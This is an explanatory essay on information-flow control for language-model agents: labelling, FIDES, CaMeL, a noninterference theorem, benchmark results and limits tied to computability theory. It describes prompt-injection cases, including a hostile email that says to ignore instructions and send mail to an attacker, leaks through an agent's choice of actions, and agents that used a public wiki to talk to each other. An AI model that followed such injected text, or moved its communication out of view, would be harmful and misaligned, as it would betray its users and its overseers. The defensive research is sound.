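Software can track data through an ordinary program one variable at a time, but there is no comparable way to track it through a language model. The standard design computes each new token by mixing information from all the earlier tokens, in proportions that depend on the text and are almost never exactly zero. Showing that one sentence in the prompt had no effect on the answer would require analysing billions of weights for every alternative to that sentence.

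Tracking only the text that the model copies wouldn't help much, because prompt injection is closer to an implicit flow. An agent that follows the instruction "forward the last invoice" may never repeat those words, yet they determine what it does next.

The enforcing software therefore treats the model as a black box and assumes that everything the model read affected everything it wrote. In Costa and colleagues' basic design, a conversation carries the combined label of all its messages, and so does any reply based on it. After the agent reads one email from a stranger, its later replies in that conversation all count as untrusted, even those unrelated to the email.

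Because of this caution, the guarantee does not depend on the model's size or training. The proof holds for any model because it allows for the possibility that the attacker dictated every word of the reply. DP-SGD similarly works for any network because it clips whatever gradient the network produces.

Labelling can be less cautious. Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, look for the messages that influenced a reply and regenerate it from those alone, so the new reply can have a less restrictive label. A proof for such a method must also account for how it chose the messages, since that choice may depend on the ones it left out.

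### The email agent, step by step

In Costa and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker.

| Step | What happens | Label on the model's context | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user makes her request | public, trusted | none needed |
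| 2 | The model asks to read the emails | public, trusted | the software allows it |
| 3 | The software adds the emails to the context | secret, untrusted | none needed |
| 4 | The model asks to email the attacker | secret, untrusted | the software blocks it |

The software applies two fixed rules before it sends anything. The integrity rule permits a consequential action only if the request and its details are trusted. The confidentiality rule permits an email only if every recipient may read the information in it. The attacker's email breaks both rules, so the software blocks it without having to recognise the attack.

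The confidentiality rule alone wouldn't prevent prompt injection, because a hostile message could still make the agent send the manager a false report. But the agent could send the emails' contents only to people already allowed to read them. With only the integrity rule, secrets could still leave, but only through the actions of a model that had read nothing untrusted. Costa and colleagues treat such releases as intentional, although they acknowledge elsewhere that models make mistakes even when all their data is trustworthy.

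The integrity rule keeps the agent secure, but it also blocks the summary that the user asked for. The context is already untrusted by the time the model has written the summary, and the software can't distinguish a legitimate request from a hijacked one.

### Keeping the message out of the context

The model often doesn't need to see a message in order to handle it. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward her three latest emails to her manager. The software can store the emails in a variable and give the model only the variable's name. The model then writes

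```
read_emails(number=3)
send_message(to=manager, message=#read_emails_0)
```

The software fills in the text after the model has made its request. No stranger's words had entered the model's context by then, so the choice of action and the recipient are both trusted. The message body is still secret and untrusted, so the rule for sending must accept untrusted text there while requiring a trusted request, a trusted recipient and a manager who is allowed to read those emails. A hostile email reaches the manager as text, but it can't change where the emails go.

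A summary requires a model to read the emails. The software can start a separate model call for this, with no tools and no access to the main conversation:

```
read_emails(number=3)
query_llm(prompt="Summarise", input=#read_emails_0)
send_message(to=manager, message=#query_llm_0)
```

This follows a design that Willison proposed in 2023. A hostile email may take over the isolated model and make the summary false, but that model can only return text. The software stores the text in another variable with the emails' label, and the main model still sees only that variable's name. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' agent, hides a result this way only if the result would make the context's label more restrictive.

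Garby and colleagues use an example to show how precisely the resulting guarantee must be read. A user asks an agent to find an email about a meeting and send a reminder to the person who wrote it. The attacker adds a postscript in which "Bob" mentions a family emergency and asks for a cancellation note instead. A simple agent sent the cancellation. In the protected version, the main model writes a complete program before it accesses the mailbox. The program contains the subject and text of the reminder, and an isolated model extracts only the sender's address. This version sent the correct reminder.

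The sending function in that example checks that the subject and body are trusted, so the guarantee covers those two parts but not the recipient, which came from the hostile email. A different postscript might have caused the isolated model to return the attacker's address, and the software would have sent the correct reminder there.

Neither method is enough when the agent must read untrusted text to decide what to do. If a user says "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", the main model can't choose its actions without learning what the tasks are.

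### A noninterference theorem for agents

The agents in Garby and colleagues' examples are programs in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language they designed for this purpose. Every value in the language has a label. A program can send text to a model, receive a reply, copy a conversation temporarily and clear it. An isolated model call is a short program that copies the conversation, clears the copy, asks the model a question and returns to the original. If the model replies with code, the code runs with the label of the conversation that produced it, as though it were inside a branch that depended on everything in that conversation.

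The theorem covers every program in the language that makes no deliberate exceptions to the labels, including agents that write and run new code. Take an observer who can see only data with certain labels, and two starting points that look the same to that observer. Let μ(q) be the probability that the program finishes with visible result q from the first starting point, and ν(q) the probability from the second. Garby and colleagues prove that a single distribution, with total probability at most 1, is at least as large as both μ and ν at every q. This is equivalent to

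Σ max(μ(q), ν(q)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all visible results.

For example, a program is allowed to answer "yes" with probability 0.6 for one secret and 0.9 for another, and otherwise never finish, because the sum is 0.9. It is not allowed to answer "yes" with probability 0.6 for one secret and "no" with probability 0.6 for the other, because the sum would be 1.2.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running the program, which skips each calculation as soon as its label makes it invisible to the observer. This version never uses the hidden data, so it behaves identically from both starting points. It also produces every visible result at least as often as the real program, because a skipped calculation can't get stuck. Its results therefore give the single distribution that the theorem requires.

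The theorem is probabilistic because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Two runs can end differently by chance, and only the probabilities have to match. If the program always finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so the inequality implies that they are equal, and protected data then has no influence on what the observer sees.

The theorem is also termination-insensitive, which means that protected data may affect whether the program finishes. A run that the software blocks counts as unfinished. This exception has a measurable size. For any set T of visible results, the inequality implies

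ν(T) ≤ μ(T) + (the probability that the first run doesn't finish).

This has the form of differential privacy with ε = 0 and the chance of not finishing as δ. If a program fails to finish 2% of the time from either starting point, no visible result can be more than two percentage points more likely from one than from the other. But a program like Fenton's, which stops for one secret and finishes for the other, can reveal a whole bit. One bit may be harmless, but something outside the protected program can extract a secret bit by bit if it keeps restarting the program with new questions. Twenty such answers are enough to pick out one salary from about a million possibilities. For untrusted data, the exception means a hostile message may be able to stop the agent from sending a legitimate reminder. The theorem applies only to final results, so it doesn't cover leaks through running time.

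Garby and colleagues wrote the whole development in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. Lean has verified the noninterference theorem for the agent language. It has also verified that the interpreter, which runs the agents and calls the model, produces results with the probabilities used in the theorem. This closes a common gap, where researchers prove something about a design but run separately written code.

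The proofs assume that the model replies at random, with unknown probabilities that depend only on the conversation it receives. A model provider that kept memories between conversations would violate this assumption, because text from an isolated call could influence the main call. The proofs don't cover the code that contacts the model over the network. They also don't cover real mailboxes and bank accounts, because the calculus represents all data sources inside the program.

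The theorem guarantees only that untrusted data had no influence on any value that passes a check for trusted data. An agent whose sending function contains no such check satisfies the theorem and can still email anything to anyone. The developer of the tools has to set the policy by labeling the incoming data correctly and putting the checks in the right places.

### Declassification and endorsement

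Strict noninterference would forbid many things people want, such as a company publishing its average salary, because that figure depends on secret data. Declassification is a deliberate exception that releases secret data, or something calculated from it, to people who couldn't otherwise see it. Endorsement is the corresponding exception for integrity, which treats untrusted data as trusted.

For example, an agent might sort incoming emails into categories and put the category in the subject line of its reply. An isolated model reads each email and returns one of eight categories. The result is untrusted, so a sending function that requires a trusted subject would reject it. The program can check that the result is one of the eight categories and then endorse it. An attacker can then influence which category appears, which is at most three bits of influence, but can't write their own subject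 line. FIDES supports similar exceptions by recording a value's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer while rejecting free text.

Limiting the number of bits an attacker can influence doesn't limit the harm, since one bit is enough to approve a fraudulent invoice. Some tasks don't allow even this kind of limit. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent has to endorse an account number from the file, and no short list contains all the acceptable account numbers. Garby and colleagues argue that this endorsement is legitimate because the user has chosen to trust the file, but if an attacker has replaced the file's contents, the money goes to the attacker.

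In the calculus, code that runs because of untrusted data can't endorse anything effectively, since its results keep the untrusted label of the context in which they arose. An attacker can get around this if the program endorses hostile text and then uses it to generate more code, because the new code runs as trusted and can itself endorse data. Garby and colleagues propose an extra tag that marks endorsed data and prevents a second endorsement, though they don't yet have a precise definition of what this achieves.

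The other restriction is a theorem that a program keeps its full confidentiality guarantee however often it endorses untrusted data and whatever the attacker writes. An endorsement can therefore lead an agent to pay the wrong person, but it can't remove the secret label from the payroll. The same proof works with the two kinds of label swapped, so a program that declassifies secrets keeps its protection against untrusted data.

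## Information-flow control in language-model agents: results and gaps

An agent that refuses every request satisfies noninterference, so researchers must separately measure how much useful work a protected agent can do. Many of them use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, travel booking, a bank and the chat program Slack. The version that Costa and colleagues used to test their agent FIDES has 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or a payment, and 36 injection tasks, which are things an attacker wants the agent to do.

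The security tests pair every user task with every injection task from the same setting. The attacker knows which tools the agent has and places instructions in data the agent will read. Small programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

FIDES labels data by trustworthiness and permitted readers, and applies the integrity rule, the confidentiality rule or a combination of the two, depending on the tool. Its main model, the planner, receives the trusted parts of a tool's result and variable names in place of the rest. From a list of bank transactions, for example, it receives the amounts and dates but not the subject lines, which a stranger could have written. The planner may open a variable, but doing so makes the planner's context untrusted.

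With OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 152 times. A defence that asks the model to discard unnecessary tools before it starts reduced this to 20. FIDES with its policy checks off allowed 21, because nothing stopped the planner from reading hostile text and then continuing. With the checks on, no attack succeeded, even against a simple agent that hid nothing from its model.

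AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any injection task used it, which made the labels correct by construction. AgentDojo's automatic checks also counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers rejected them after inspection, leaving a count of zero. In cases of this kind, the software had blocked the action, the policy permitted it, or the attack had changed only some text. The result confirms that the software enforces its policy when the labels are correct. The experiment tried only one method of attack, so the reason to expect the same result against others is how the software works.

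Security was expensive. The table gives the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Simple agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

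FIDES, which hides untrusted text in variables, had a task completion rate 8 percentage points higher than the simple agent with checks but 34 points lower than the undefended agent. Some of this loss occurred because GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary tool calls. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

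A better model can't recover all of the loss, because in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the software can't distinguish from a prompt injection. Sometimes trusted data is enough for the agent to act. When a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction, the planner judged transactions by amount alone and never opened a subject line, so its context stayed trusted and the software let it change the password.

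### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, restricts the planner further. The planner reads only the user's request and writes a Python program for the whole task, as in Garby and colleagues' protected agent. A hostile email can change the value of a variable but can't add a step to the program.

This alone doesn't protect the data used in a correctly chosen step, such as the address an email is sent to (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The interpreter that runs CaMeL's program therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a short policy program checks these records and allows or denies the call.

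According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with little change in the number of tasks completed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. However, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a reduction of up to 30% in completed tasks for agents of this kind, including FIDES and CaMeL.

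CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, so it is a poor fit for a request like "complete the tasks due today". The planner in FIDES can open a variable and read it, though doing so restricts what the planner can do next.

### Why secrets get a weaker guarantee

For confidential data, Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of actions.

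Suppose an agent reads its user's confidential test result and then emails a stranger one of two public leaflets, depending on the result. A check on the message's contents would allow either leaflet because both are public, but the stranger can infer the result from which one arrives. This is an implicit flow, which noninterference forbids.

To test for explicit secrecy, one takes the steps of an actual run and keeps them fixed. Let g be the combined effect of those steps on the stored data. The requirement is that

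if d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too.

The steps "send leaflet A" and "send leaflet B" each have a public effect that does not depend on the test result. The agent therefore satisfies explicit secrecy, although the stranger learns the result. If the agent copied the result into the email, g itself would produce different public data for different results, and the agent would violate explicit secrecy.

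To prevent the leaflet leak, the software would have to block every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret. An assistant working in a private mailbox could then hardly search the web or write to outsiders. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, and note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, also tolerate this kind of leak.

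The policy already imposes the equivalent restriction for integrity, because it permits a consequential action only if the model chose it in a trusted context. A stranger's message therefore can't influence that choice unless the policy makes an exception, such as accepting a yes-or-no answer drawn from the message.

Explicit secrecy protects well against an agent that copies secrets by accident, but a hijacked agent could deliberately leak them through its choice of actions, a little with each one. If outgoing messages also require a trusted context, an attacker can't direct those choices.

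### Completing more tasks with fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to protected agents. Real products generally ask the user before any consequential action. An undefended agent's score therefore assumes a user who approves everything, while the scores for FIDES assume that nobody approves anything. They measure instead how many tasks an agent completes without approval, and how many approvals it needs if the user always grants them. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were:

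| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Simple agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia is an agent built on FIDES. Its planner has access to the labels and policies, and must justify opening a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text once, such as a harmless email listing ten tasks, instead of approving each of the ten actions that follow.

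These changes affect only the planner. The software that enforces the policy is unchanged, so Prudentia keeps the guarantee of FIDES. However, an endorsement is a larger exception than an approval, because a user who mistakenly endorses a hostile list releases everything on it at once. The gain also varies with the model. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

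Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, which simulates the websites GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted an undefended agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. This was an easy test of usefulness, since the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and it could do both without reading anything other people had written.

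### Agents that run arbitrary commands

Many agents now use a shell, a command line for running other programs. An email tool has one known effect, but a short shell command may start a script that opens hundreds of files and contacts several websites. Software can't reliably predict these effects from the command.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore monitors the command as it runs. The shell records which files the command opens and which sites it contacts, and combines their labels into one. It holds file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then applies them only if the policy or the user allows it. It checks network requests before they leave, because a sent request can't be undone. The labels stay attached to the files, so an agent can't remove a secret's label by saving the secret to a file and reading it back later.

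The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, on 17 office tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In the security test, they let the adversary dictate everything the model wrote as soon as hostile text reached it, instead of relying on a particular prompt injection. This matches the assumption behind the cautious labelling rule, so the result doesn't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists manipulation.

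They compared Flowsh with sandboxes, which restrict an agent to fixed lists of files and sites. With no user available to approve exceptions, the results were:

| Defence | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
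| Labels on the agent but not inside the shell | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

Flowsh completed more tasks than the other two defences that stopped every attack. It completed all 18 runs of office tasks that used only trusted data, and all 6 that used untrusted but public data. It completed only 6 of the 27 runs that involved both untrusted and confidential data, a combination that email assistants handle routinely.

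This happens because labels spread. Once an agent has read one stranger's email and one private file, its context is both untrusted and confidential, and most outgoing messages then break the policy. Flowsh spreads labels further because it treats opening a file as reading all of it, gives everything from a site such as GitHub the same label, and labels a command's output according to all of its inputs, even those that didn't affect it. Kim and colleagues explain that tracking data more finely inside programs would require separate analysis for each programming language and would often slow the programs down.

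Flowsh handles label spread mainly by letting the user approve exceptions. With a user available, it completed 21 of the 27 difficult runs. Across all the office tasks, it completed 88.2% and made 1.2 approval requests per completed task. An agent that ran in the permissive sandbox and asked whenever it couldn't guarantee safety completed 96.1% but made 6.7 requests per completed task. On Terminal-Bench, Flowsh reduced requests from 9.7 to 0.4 per completed task. Its runs took 17% to 34% longer than those in the permissive sandbox.

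### Systems that cover more

FIDES and CaMeL assume that the planner and the user's request are trustworthy. GAAP, the system presented in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026), avoids this assumption by guaranteeing only the confidentiality of the user's private data. This guarantee holds even if an attacker has compromised the model.

GAAP stores private items, such as a passport number, under names. The agent writes a program that refers to the names, and GAAP tracks the values as the program runs. Before a tool call discloses an item to a new recipient, GAAP asks the user for permission and saves the answer for later tasks. It also logs disclosures. Once an airline has received the passport number, any later message from the airline might contain it. Before the agent forwards a booking confirmation from the airline to a friend,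 GAAP therefore checks whether the friend is allowed to receive the passport number.

In the tests, GAAP blocked every attack that tried to disclose private data and reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 10%. Because it doesn't protect integrity, a hijacked agent could still book the wrong flight with an airline that is allowed to have the passport number. The guarantee holds only if users keep private data out of their prompts and the descriptions of who receives the data from each tool are accurate.

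Labels also need to persist across requests, because hostile text that the agent saves during one request may affect a later one. *SPA* (2026) presents an agent that keeps labels on stored results and writes a complete plan for each request, so the software can check all of the plan's dependencies before any tool runs.

The proofs behind these systems differ in strength. Garby and colleagues' agent language has a machine-checked noninterference theorem that allows for random replies, while the explicit-secrecy proof for FIDES treats the model as deterministic. Flowsh and GAAP enforce fixed rules on everything that passes through them, so their guarantees hold only if nothing bypasses the monitor. If the record of opened files overflows, for instance, Flowsh assumes the command may have read any file.

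### Measuring influence instead of assuming it

All of these systems assume that everything a model has read affected everything it then wrote. Other researchers try to identify which inputs affected the output, so that fewer labels spread. *RTBAS* (2025) describes an agent that asks the user to confirm a tool call only when it can't ensure that the call is safe. To decide which earlier text is relevant, the agent uses either a second model as a judge or the planner's attention, the internal numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others.

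Both are estimates. RTBAS limits the damage from a wrong estimate by removing restricted text that it classifies as irrelevant from the context. If that text was relevant, the planner lacks something it needed, but it can't copy the removed text. As with Siddiqui and colleagues' method, a full proof would also have to cover the choice of what to remove.

DAPLab's GIF replaces the yes-or-no label with a number. It calculates how strongly small changes to a stretch of input would change the output, and uses this to estimate an upper limit on the mutual information between the two, which is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output on average, in bits. DAPLab has a machine-checked proof for part of the theory, but applying the theory to a large model requires approximations.

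Even an exact value would not be a worst-case guarantee against prompt injection, because mutual information is an average. Suppose one email in a million contains a phrase that makes the agent send out the payroll, and no other email has this effect. The mutual information between the email and the action is only about 0.00002 bits, but an attacker can write that email. A measure like GIF could help developers find where labels spread needlessly, but using it to remove labels would turn the guarantee into an estimate.

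### Use in products

Some products now offer information-flow control for agents, so far only as an experimental option. In May, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to its announcement, most agents in production rely on a defensive prompt or a handwritten list of permitted actions. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar option in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line. Users have to switch it on, and it covers only selected GitHub tools.

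GitHub's server can also label what it sends an agent. It marks files and discussions from public projects as public and untrusted, and those from private projects as private and trusted. Researchers had earlier shown that a stranger could get an agent to publish material from a private project by posting a request in a public one. With the labels, an agent can work without interruption until it has read both kinds of material, after which it can't post publicly on its own.

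### Wrong labels and policies

These GitHub labels are simple enough to use widely, but they can be wrong. For example, if an employee copies a stranger's text into a private project, the text is labeled trusted. Proofs about the enforcing software don't cover this case, because they assume the labels are correct.

Costa and colleagues face the same problem with email. They use a message's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although somebody may have shared it more widely. They also suggest that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a detector finds no injection in it, but warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee. An attacker who fools the detector can then get a malicious document marked as trusted.

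A safer default is to give unknown data the most restrictive label, but this makes labels spread faster. In one of Flowsh's example configurations, an unlabeled file counts as untrusted and readable only by the user. GAAP treats all data as untrusted, so it doesn't need to decide which data to trust. Its designers hope that volunteers will write and publicly audit the tool descriptions.

A policy can also permit too much even when the labels are right. Microsoft's example policy for chat messages lets an agent send confidential data to anyone if the agent's context is trusted, even though the planner may have misunderstood the user. Kim and colleagues note that removing the exception for trusted contexts would also catch such mistakes, but the agent would have to request approval more often.

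### Users who approve too much

Approval is the weakest part of these designs because it depends on a person who may not be paying attention. According to Anthropic figures cited by Kim and colleagues, users of its coding agent approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone is little evidence of carelessness. The declining attention is more worrying because a single careless approval can let an attack succeed.

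The experiments measure how much a protected agent reduces the number of decisions a user has to make, but they don't measure this risk. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a user would stop any harmful action, and Kim and colleagues simulate a user who never makes a mistake. With that simulated user, no attack succeeded even in the sandbox that allows everything.

The designers reply that people judge rare requests more carefully. In 39 of 45 attacks on Flowsh, the first request the user saw was for the attack itself. The software can also show exactly which files would change or who would receive the data, whereas an ordinary agent shows only a command. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether this information leads to better decisions.

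### False text without a forbidden action

A hostile email can corrupt a summary without causing any action that the policy forbids. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the isolated model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person, as the user asked. They don't count such cases as successful attacks, which is consistent with their policy.

They suggest a stricter policy that also requires the message's contents to be trusted. This stops the attack, but it also stops the agent from sending any summary of strangers' emails. A milder remedy is to keep the label on the summary and show the reader that it came from untrusted sources, leaving the reader to decide whether to believe it.

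The false text can also bypass the labels through the user. If a summary wrongly reports that a supplier has changed its bank account, the user may tell the agent to pay the new account. The software trusts that instruction because it came from the user, and makes the payment.

### Timing and other side channels

An observer can sometimes learn a secret from how long an agent takes, how large its encrypted messages are or the order in which it calls its tools. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and message length from their model, and explicit secrecy does not cover the order of tool calls. They argue that a system that closed all of these channels would let an agent do very little, and that most known attacks copy data directly.

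Developers can close some channels by treating them as ordinary outputs. Microsoft suggests treating a displayed link to an unapproved site as a public message, because the address can carry data. Flowsh applies the same rule to every web request, even one that only fetches a page. Kim and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI agents with permission only to read the web wrote to a public wiki and used it to communicate with other agents. Flowsh also counts listing a folder as reading it, because a file's existence may be secret.

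## Why these guarantees are compatible with the impossibility theorems

DP-SGD comes with a privacy proof for any network it trains, and Garby and colleagues' agent language has a noninterference theorem for any model it calls. Both look like counterexamples to the view that nobody can give a worst-case guarantee for an open-ended model. The argument is short:

1. The general claim is that nobody can prove, for any system that trains or runs an open-ended model, that the system has a safety property for every input and every adversary allowed by the stated assumptions.
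2. Differential privacy and noninterference are such properties. They concern what a system does, and some systems have them while others don't.
3. People have proved that some systems which train or run open-ended models have these properties.
4. The general claim is therefore false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the general claim has to reject premise 2 or 3, or restate premise 1. Careful authors already state the claim more narrowly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that "alignment cannot be reliably guaranteed across open-ended deployment conditions", but accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide whether an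 arbitrary AI is aligned, then argues that developers can still build provably aligned AIs out of proven parts.

Even if nobody defends the unqualified claim, the argument raises a puzzle, because Rice's theorem covers noninterference along with every other non-trivial property of what programs do. If the theorem is a reason to expect no guarantees about harm, it should also be a reason to expect none about influence.

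### Influence is no easier to check

Influence properties are generally hard to check for arbitrary programs, even though they require no description of the outside world, so ease of checking does not explain why the proofs exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who reads a program and must decide whether it may run. He asks what such a gatekeeper can confirm. A procedure confirms a category of programs if it eventually says yes to every program in the category and never says yes to any other. It may run forever on the others. He compares three rules:

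| Rule | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| The program publishes the same report whichever of two secrets it receives | No | No |
| The program eventually answers every request | No | No |

For the first rule, the gatekeeper can run the program and wait. If the forbidden operation happens, the program has definitely violated the rule, but if it hasn't happened yet, it still might.

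The second rule is a form of noninterference, and no procedure can confirm every case of compliance or every violation. Let Q be any program, and let the secret be 0 or 1. Consider a program that runs Q with no visible effects and publishes the secret if Q stops. It complies exactly when Q never stops, so a procedure that confirmed every case of compliance would also confirm that Q runs forever whenever it does, which no procedure can do. Now consider a program that publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs Q first and publishes 0 only if Q stops. This program violates the rule exactly when Q never stops, so confirming every violation is impossible for the same reason.

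The result depends on what the observer can see. Pérez-Acle's observer sees everything the program publishes but has no clock. Garby and colleagues' definition allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes, so the second program complies in both cases. Under that definition, one could confirm any violation by a deterministic program by running it with both secrets until two different results appeared, but compliance would remain impossible to confirm in general. Influence is therefore harder to check than a forbidden operation under Pérez-Acle's definition, and about equally hard under Garby and colleagues'.

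Short programs show a similar difference. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions in a small programming language. His sound methods certified 98.2% of them for the forbidden-operation rule, but for confidentiality they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose true status he could establish.

A time limit makes all three rules decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But a gatekeeper who is always right can't be much faster than that. If the gatekeeper's procedure finishes well before the limit, a program has time to run that procedure on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicts, so the procedure is wrong about that program. For a machine with m bits of memory, the relevant limit is about 2^m steps, which is too many to run even when m is a few hundred.

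### Checking differential privacy

Barthe, Chadha and colleagues (2019) proved in *Deciding Differential Privacy for Programs with Finite Inputs and Outputs* that differential privacy is also undecidable, even for programs with one yes-or-no input and one yes-or-no output. Suppose such a program runs another program, Q, and returns its own input if Q stops. If Q never stops, the program returns nothing for either input, so it is perfectly private. If Q stops, the output reveals the input, so the program is not differentially private for any finite ε. Deciding whether the program is private therefore requires deciding whether Q stops, which no algorithm can do for every Q.

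Programs without loops always stop, but they remain hard to check. Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser (2019), in *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private*, show this with a variant of the coin-flipping survey. Take a logical formula with two groups of variables, x and y. The program receives one secret bit and picks a random x. It then publishes x together with the secret bit, which it flips with probability

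(1 − s(x)) / 2,

where s(x) is the share of all possible y that make the formula true. The original survey gives a false answer with probability 1/4, which results in ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The new program has the same guarantee only if it flips the bit with probability at least 1/4 for every x, and therefore only if s(x) is at most 1/2 for every x. With 50 variables in each group, there are about 10^15 values of x, and each has about 10^15 values of y to count. For some formulas there are shortcuts, but nobody knows one that always works.

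The problem is coNP^#P-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably much harder. Even approximating ε is NP-hard. For programs with loops but finite memory, *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* (Bun, Gaboardi and Glinskih, 2023) proves that the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The paper also shows that the problem stays hard even when the program is known to be either perfectly private or clearly not private enough.

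Verifying a privacy guarantee is harder for an outsider who can run a program but not read it. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, prove that verifying a guarantee by running the program is at least as hard as breaking it. If r runs on each dataset are enough to verify a guarantee, then every program that falls clearly short of it has two neighbouring datasets that an adversary can tell apart with r runs. A strong guarantee is supposed to rule out even leaks that take a huge number of runs to notice, so no test that uses only a few runs can verify it.

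A tester who knows nothing about how a program works cannot verify differential privacy with δ = 0 through any number of runs, because an output might be possible for one dataset and impossible for its neighbour, but so rare that it never appears in the test. With a positive δ, the tester needs about 1/δ² runs on each dataset, and even then can verify only a weaker guarantee that may fail for some unlikely datasets. For VaultGemma's δ, that would be about 8 × 10^19 complete training runs per dataset.

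Tests can still find mistakes. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes tests that run a mechanism millions of times on very small datasets and look for an outcome whose probability changes more than the claimed guarantee allows. A single such outcome disproves the guarantee.

### Building the guarantee in

These impossibility theorems are all about deciding whether an arbitrary program has a property. DP-SGD and label enforcement don't require this. Both put an unknown component inside a program that has the property whatever the component does.

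*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a folder containing a file whose existence is secret. Untrusted programs can list the folder, and the administrators want each program to behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. This is a noninterference property. No checker can decide it for every program, and no monitor can enforce it by watching a single run, because the property compares that run with one that never happened. But the administrators can rewrite every program so that the file is left out whenever the program lists the folder. This prevents programs from reacting to the file and doesn't change the behavior of those that would have ignored it, so the administrators don't need to determine which programs would have violated the property.

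The difference lies in what has to be true for every program M:

- Inspection: for every M, a checker correctly decides whether M has the property.
- Construction: for every M, the rewritten program W(M) has the property.

Rice's theorem rules out a general algorithm for deciding whether an arbitrary model M has a given nontrivial behavioral property. It does not rule out a proof that W(M), the system formed by placing M inside a wrapper W, has that property for every M. Such a proof can be short because it uses only what W does. Confirming that a given system has the form W(M) means checking how its parts fit together. That is a property of the program's text, and Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's behavior.

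In DP-SGD, M is the calculation that produces a gradient, and W clips the gradient and adds noise. In an email agent, M is the language model, and W is the software that labels what the model reads and blocks actions that the labels don't permit. A larger or stranger M is harder to inspect, but both proofs still hold.

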